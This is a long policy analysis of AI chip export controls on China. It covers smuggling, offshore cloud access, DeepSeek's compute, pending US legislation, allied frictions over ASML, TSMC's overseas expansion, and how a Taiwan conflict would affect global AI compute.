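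The testimony shows that smuggling happens, but not how much. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from scattered press reports, court cases and resale listings. Even 140,000 chips would be a serious leak, though smaller than Huawei's one-time supply of TSMC processors.

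Chinese companies can also rent accelerators that never enter China. Export law mainly governs where a chip goes, so a Chinese developer could usually log in to a data center in Malaysia or Indonesia legally. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia under such an arrangement. Total rented capacity is hard to estimate because cloud companies rarely publish their customers' names.

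Renting chips to foreign customers weakens a government's leverage less than smuggling does, because the chips stay in a known building and the operator can cut off the customer. But a customer who has already trained a model can keep it. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule as a first step toward keeping Chinese firms off clusters large enough to train advanced models.

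### DeepSeek and the three-month gap

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run cost only $5.6 million, according to its technical report. That figure assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

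Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3, to satisfy the first version of the rules. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so V3 is poor evidence of what a company can do without good American chips. The reported training cost of $5.6 million also leaves out earlier experiments and the purchase of hardware. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia accelerators of the H800's generation. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

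DeepSeek showed that good engineering can replace a lot of compute. Its V3 model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This was far less than the largest American training runs of the time, but still three times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

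Nearly two years later, Chinese developers are still close behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that China's best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap can be this small despite Huawei's enormous deficit in compute because trailing developers can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025. A company also needs much less compute to train one strong model than to run thousands of experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users.

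Raschka's estimate compares only released models, and American companies have stronger ones in-house. Nobody can observe how far China would have come with unlimited chips, so a small gap doesn't prove that the controls did nothing, but it weakens the claim that they can keep a dangerous capability from China for long. The controls have done more to limit how many copies of a capable model China can run, which matters if military or economic power comes to depend on large numbers of AI agents.

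### Costs, and the chance of a backfire

Controls also hurt the companies that lose sales. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, erasing about $130 billion in total value. The suppliers also lost revenue and bank credit, and the paper found no sign that they replaced their Chinese customers with American or allied ones.

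The study covers many kinds of technology, so it may overstate the harm to makers of AI accelerators. Nvidia has had more demand than it can meet, so it can usually sell elsewhere the chips it can't send to China. Toolmakers are more vulnerable to losing Chinese sales, because China is building many factories and few other countries buy as much of the older equipment.

The more serious worry is that controls speed up China's own industry. The extra research spending that Clayton and colleagues found among Chinese firms does not necessarily mean more chips. A simple calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose unrestricted sales would bring China 2 million H100 equivalents a year, and that Huawei's output of 0.88 million would grow by 50 percent a year alongside them. Suppose a ban makes Huawei's output double every year instead. After t years, the ban has raised Huawei's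 annual output by

0.88 × (2^t − 1.5^t) million.

This exceeds the 2 million lost imports after about two and a quarter years. From then on, the ban gives China more new compute each year than open sales would, although China needs longer to make up the shortfall from the first years. But if imports would also have doubled every year, the ban never gives China more new compute in any year, because 0.88 × 2^t is always smaller than 2 × 2^t.

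Export controls are therefore most likely to backfire when the alternative is a small, fixed amount of trade and a lack of money or customers is holding Chinese producers back. Chinese producers currently have money and customers but lack HBM and EUV machines, so the controls are unlikely to backfire before 2030. The risk is higher for equipment that Chinese toolmakers can almost build already.

### Three bills in one defense act

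Executive rules can change within weeks, as the H20's history shows. Congress is now trying to write some of them into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Negotiators then had to merge the two.

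| Bill | What it would restrict | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | accelerators | bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits remote access |
| Chip Security Act | smuggling | requires location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | chipmaking equipment | presses allies to match American controls, then extends those controls to their firms |

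Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, and that he gave it shortly before Huang's hearing. Politico called Scott's support a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress still had to publish and vote on the final text, and the president had to sign it.

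A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar measure out of the defense act. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. The Megaspeed affair has since weakened Nvidia's position, and Trump may have to bargain with Congress, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Support for tighter controls also crosses party lines. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chips when he met Xi Jinping in September, as Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

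The AI Overwatch Act may change less than its name suggests. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the Act's 18-month ban would mostly turn existing policy into law, and it leaves room for sales of the H200, which is a generation older. The Act's provisions on remote access would close a larger gap in the controls.

The Chip Security Act would help with verification as well as with denying access to chips. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps unworkable. But three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software.

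### The MATCH Act and the allies

The MATCH Act is the bill that would affect ASML most directly. The original version would have banned sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies for tighter restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. According to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), a lobbying group's endorsement, allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to claim authority over every allied chipmaking tool built with American technology.

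Accounts differ on whether ASML could still service machines it has already sold in China under the MATCH Act. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described servicing as barred. The bill as first introduced in the U.S. Congress required American officials to seek allied license requirements for servicing at listed factories, "with a licensing policy of denial", which amounts to a ban. In December, Al-Eqtisadiah reported that negotiators had softened this to a requirement for American permission. How much that helps ASML depends on whether the final text still requires officials to refuse permission.

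Lithography machines need spare parts, software and frequent adjustment. A ban on new machines limits how fast SMIC can grow, whereas a ban on servicing could reduce what it makes today. A servicing ban would also give Chinese factories an urgent reason to accept domestic machines they would otherwise reject.

The Dutch government objects to both the content and the method of the US bill to curb ASML's sales. In November Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The government had already told Politico that such US reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Dutch ministers have lobbied in Washington since at least June, and *Dutch government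 irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) describes their second trip. They have also sought help in Brussels (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*).

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The company could survive that loss, especially while demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere is strong. The Dutch complaint about sovereignty is harder to resolve with money. Washington can probably force ASML to comply because the company needs American components, but each use of that power gives European firms a reason to design their products without those components.

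Japan would face the same deadline. Its 2023 controls cover 23 types of equipment, but Tokyo Electron, its largest toolmaker, earned about 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025. South Korea has a different problem. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that need foreign tools, and in 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission to import American equipment with approval for 2026 only. Seoul therefore has a strong interest in exemptions, and Washington can use each renewal to ask for cooperation on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

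### China's counter-leverage

China can also restrict exports that other countries need. It began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023. China banned sales of both metals to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington restricted HBM. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for seven rare earths used in the strong magnets inside car motors and chipmaking machines. Some foreign car plants soon ran short. That October it announced rules covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the U.S. foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology.

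The threat worked. When Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, China agreed to suspend the new rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, although it had long insisted that it would not trade away security controls.

The Netherlands had a similar experience that autumn. After it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. European carmakers began to run out of parts, and within weeks the Dutch government suspended its order. Any Dutch government that considers stopping ASML's service engineers will weigh the risk of similar retaliation.

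Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing has already attacked the three American bills on those grounds. If the bills become law, a president will find it harder to trade the controls away in the next dispute. But China will keep its hold over rare earths until other countries build their own mines and refineries, and allies without such a law can still make separate deals.

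## What would new factories abroad, or a war over Taiwan, do to the lever?

TSMC is building plants in Arizona and Japan that can make AI processors, but it is still building most of its new capacity in Taiwan. Production that moves to the United States or its allies stays out of China's reach, so the move mainly weakens Taiwan's own bargaining position. A blockade or war would cut off everyone's supply of Taiwanese chips at once. On rough assumptions, a year without those chips would leave the world with less than half the AI compute it would otherwise have, and would sharply reduce the American lead over China in new chips.

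### What TSMC is building abroad

On December 4, 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona chip factory. At the ceremony, Trump put the company's American investment at $365 billion and said the plant would make the world's first 1.4-nanometer chips. TSMC later told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion, according to ifeng's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026). Chief executive C. C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that volume production of A14, TSMC's 1.4-nanometer process, was scheduled for 2028. The new plant has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), so TSMC will almost certainly make A14 chips in Taiwan first.

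| Plant | Process | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | since late 2024 |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm | before 2030 |
| Arizona 4 | 2 nm or finer | early construction |
| Arizona 5 | A14 planned | no date |
| Kumamoto 1, Japan | older processes, including image sensors | since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto 2, Japan | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | older processes for cars and industry | planned for 2027 |

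The City of Phoenix reports that yields at TSMC's first Arizona plant are comparable to those in Taiwan, which many skeptics did not expect. The plant's process suits Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and in October 2025 the two companies showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. Rubin, the next generation, needs the 3-nanometer process, which Arizona will not have until late 2027. The third plant is further off, since TSMC will not start installing equipment there until September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

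In Arizona, packaging lags behind chipmaking. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC had only started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in April. Until a plant like that opens, most processors made in Arizona have to cross the Pacific to be packaged into finished accelerators. Meanwhile, TSMC is adding two more packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026).

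Wei told investors in October that TSMC would build 13 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). If the plants are of similar size, about 70 percent of the new capacity will be in Taiwan. If Taiwan has 90 percent of TSMC's capacity now and the company doubles its total at that ratio, Taiwan's share would fall only to about 80 percent.

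TSMC has commercial reasons both to build abroad and to keep most of its work in Taiwan. American customers want local supply, and Wei said in October that the company was also looking at sites in Texas and did not want to leave business to others. But TSMC expects overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years, which it can easily afford with a margin of about 66 percent.

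### Taiwan's limits on exporting its newest processes

Taiwan's government wants the newest technology to stay at home. Its amended industrial innovation law requires ministry approval for large investments abroad and lets officials attach conditions. The law's wording is general, but the premier said it would support an "N minus 1" rule, under which TSMC could use abroad only processes at least one generation behind its best, heise online's *Now official* reports. Officials later considered requiring a two-generation gap. For example, a deputy minister said that if TSMC had a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometer process in Taiwan, it could take only its 1.6-nanometer process abroad, according to Tom's Hardware.

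The one-generation rule hardly constrains TSMC's current plans. Arizona should start 3-nanometer production when Taiwan is already making 2-nanometer chips in volume, and should reach 2 nanometers around the time Taiwan moves to A14. A two-generation limit could delay Arizona's 2-nanometer plants, depending on whether officials count the 1.6-nanometer process as a separate generation. Such a delay would have only a modest effect on AI, because accelerators usually use a process that has been in production for a year or more.

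The ministry must also approve TSMC's investments abroad. By September 2026 it had approved $44 billion of the company's American investments, about a sixth of the $265 billion plan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). So far Taipei has used these powers lightly. A January 2026 trade deal with Washington, which sets a 15 percent tariff on Taiwan's exports, gives Taipei a strong reason not to block the expansion.

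### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

A buyer of leading-edge chips has three possible alternatives to TSMC. Samsung is the most experienced. It makes advanced logic in South Korea and is equipping a plant in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips. It also makes HBM, so it could in principle supply most of an accelerator. But its yields have been low, which drove several large customers to TSMC.

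Intel began making chips with its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025. It also has advanced packaging, which could matter sooner than its processors because customers can use it for chips that TSMC makes. The American government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025, and Nvidia agreed in September to invest $5 billion. Neither investment guaranteed orders for Intel's factories.

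Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy state funding, showed a working 2-nanometer transistor in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027, but it has never run a commercial factory. Designers also can't simply send a chip designed for TSMC's process to another manufacturer, because each process has its own rules for laying out circuits. Adapting a large chip and proving that it works takes a year or more.

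Intel is American, and Samsung and Rapidus are based in allied countries, so their success would make denying China chips less dependent on TSMC without helping China. They would be more useful as a backup if something disrupted TSMC in 2030 than in 2027.

### Forecasts of Taiwan's share

The research firm TrendForce forecast in December 2023 that Taiwan's share of advanced contract chipmaking would fall from 68 percent that year to 60 percent in 2027, and that the US share would rise from 12 to 17 percent. TrendForce counted chips made on processes of 16 nanometers and finer, many of which are of no use in a modern AI accelerator.

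*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a May 2024 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, projected that Taiwan's share of logic capacity below 10 nanometers would fall from 69 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2032, while the American share would rise from zero to 28 percent. The projection depends on companies building what they had announced and governments paying the subsidies they had promised. TSMC has since added $200 billion to its Arizona plans, but Intel has delayed its large Ohio site into the 2030s.

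TSMC's own forecast is more relevant to AI. In April 2025 Wei expected Arizona to have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and finer once the company completed its plan, then $165 billion. The later $100 billion could raise that share, although Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. Trump has talked of the United States winning half of the world chip market. *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (ANI, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, dismissed the idea that American capacity would rival TSMC's in Taiwan. Kung has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's construction plans support his claim at least until the early 2030s.

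### Who gains when production moves

The ability to deny China chips depends on the combined share of supply that its opponents control. Huawei is shut out of plants in Phoenix and Hsinchu alike. Washington has more direct control over a factory in Arizona, because it can regulate it under ordinary domestic law instead of claiming authority over foreign goods. Japan would gain some influence of its own once the Kumamoto plant makes 3-nanometer chips.

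New factories abroad reduce Taiwan's leverage over its friends more than its leverage over China. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office, then suspended the limits within days. Taiwan could hardly treat the United States that way now, but as long as American companies can't replace Taiwan's factories, Washington has a strong reason to take Taiwan's interests seriously. Many Taiwanese worry that TSMC's factories in Arizona will weaken that reason. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun responded in January by calling the move an extension of the industry, not a relocation.

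New factories abroad would make verification harder by adding plants to inspect. Most AI processors now come from two or three plants, while the Arizona plan alone includes 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). But the Arizona plants share one site of about 2,000 acres, which makes inspection easier, and the United States, unlike Taiwan, can sign a treaty without any dispute over its status. The harder step may be political, since an American president would have to admit inspectors acceptable to Beijing.

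### Do the chips protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" around 2000. The argument is that China would hurt its own economy by attacking Taiwan, which supplies its chips, and that the United States would have to defend factories it can't do without. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* connects the idea to the export rules, because keeping the best process in Taiwan keeps the shield in place.

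Because of export controls, Beijing would lose less of what it most wants if a war stopped TSMC's production. Taiwan still sells China large numbers of ordinary chips, but TSMC can't make the best accelerators for Chinese customers. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argued in 2025 that cutting China off from TSMC makes the destruction of TSMC more tolerable to Beijing, and that keeping China dependent would be safer. His argument is strongest if Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI threatens them, because an attack that stopped both sides' supply would hurt the United States more than China.

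A more basic objection is that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is political and much older than TSMC. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost China about 17 percent of its economic output in the first year. A government prepared to accept that would probably not call off a war because of chips. The American commitment to Taiwan also predates the island's dominance in chips. The United States sent aircraft carriers toward Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was far from the leading edge. Taiwan's chip industry probably adds something to deterrence, but Taiwan would be unwise to rely on it, and losing some production to Arizona should not change Beijing's decision much.

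### The broken nest

In "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the U.S. Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a different kind of deterrent. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, ideally through an automatic system so that Beijing could not hope that Taiwan would change its mind. The United States and its allies would evacuate the most skilled engineers. Invading would therefore not give China Taiwan's chip industry.

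The threat may be unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made the same point to legislators that year. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. Captured machines would still have some value to China, since the engineers building a Chinese EUV prototype already strip parts from old ASML equipment.

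Under the proposal, Taiwan would also have to promise to ruin its own economy, which many Taiwanese see as a reason to distrust their protectors. The plan works only if Beijing wants the factories. If China mainly wants political control, or wants to deprive the United States of chips, destroying the factories would give it part of what it wanted.

### How likely is a conflict, and what would it cost?

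Published estimates of the risk of war over Taiwan differ partly because they concern different events. American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 threat assessment that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. The Atlantic Council's 2025 survey of strategists found that 65 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who thought an attack more likely than not, rather than the probability of an attack.

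A blockade would be easier for China to carry out than an invasion. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, about 80 percent of American experts on Taiwan thought China could already enforce a blockade, but only about a quarter thought it could mount a successful invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and in CSIS's 2025 war games of a blockade, the island's natural gas ran out in about ten days. Chip factories need uninterrupted power, so China could shut them down without attacking them.

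No forecast of this kind is precise enough to plan around, but small annual risks add up. The monitoring hardware described earlier might need eight years to reach most accelerators. Over that time, an annual risk of 1 percent adds up to 8 percent, 3 percent to 22 percent, and 5 percent to 34 percent. A compute treaty that depends on Taiwan's factories would be exposed to a substantial part of that risk.

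Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, and the cost of a blockade at about 5 percent. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in December 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Rhodium's figure is lower mainly because it left out sanctions and military escalation. Both estimates came before most of today's AI investment. They are far larger than TSMC's sales, which were $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters that helps explain the difference, showing that a supplier's failure hurts customers most when its product is specialized and hard to replace.

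### A year without new chips

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the installed stock grows at the same rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, in a year. A year's new chips therefore add about 1.5 times the existing stock. If a share d of production depends on Taiwan, a year-long cutoff would prevent the addition of about 1.5 × d times that stock.

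| Share of supply lost | Compute forgone, relative to existing stock | Stock after a year, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 times | 46% |
| 70% | 1.1 times | 58% |
| 50% | 0.8 times | 70% |

The scarcest production step outside Taiwan would limit the supply of accelerators. If factories outside Taiwan made 30 percent of the processors but could package only 10 percent, the world would get 10 percent of its usual accelerators until someone built more packaging capacity. A packaging plant in Arizona may therefore do more for resilience over the next few years than another wafer factory. HBM would still come from South Korea if the fighting did not spread there.

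The result also depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the stock took 18 months to double, a year's new chips would add only 0.6 times the existing stock. But if the factories were damaged, production would not return to normal after a year. Wei says that developing a new process, building its capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years.

AI progress would slow but not stop. Existing accelerators, most of which are in the United States, would keep running. AI companies could move some of them from serving customers to training, and better algorithms would continue to get more out of the same chips.

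A war over Taiwan would raise China's share of new compute. If Nvidia lost 90 percent of its production and Huawei lost nothing, Nvidia's new compute in 2026 would fall from 26 times Huawei's to 2.6 times. But Huawei would lose its smuggled memory and the last of its foreign processors. Counting only the Ascend 950s with Chinese HBM or the slower Chinese memory, the ratio would be about 4.6 to 1. Even that assumes SMIC could keep working through a war without ASML's technicians or Japanese chemicals, which seems optimistic for more than a few months.

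ASML's factory in the Netherlands would be far from the fighting in a war over Taiwan. Anyone trying to replace TSMC's lost capacity would need ASML's EUV machines, which China would still be unable to buy. A war could therefore destroy the TSMC chokepoint and make the ASML chokepoint more important, although it would take years before new plants in America, Japan or Korea could use the machines.
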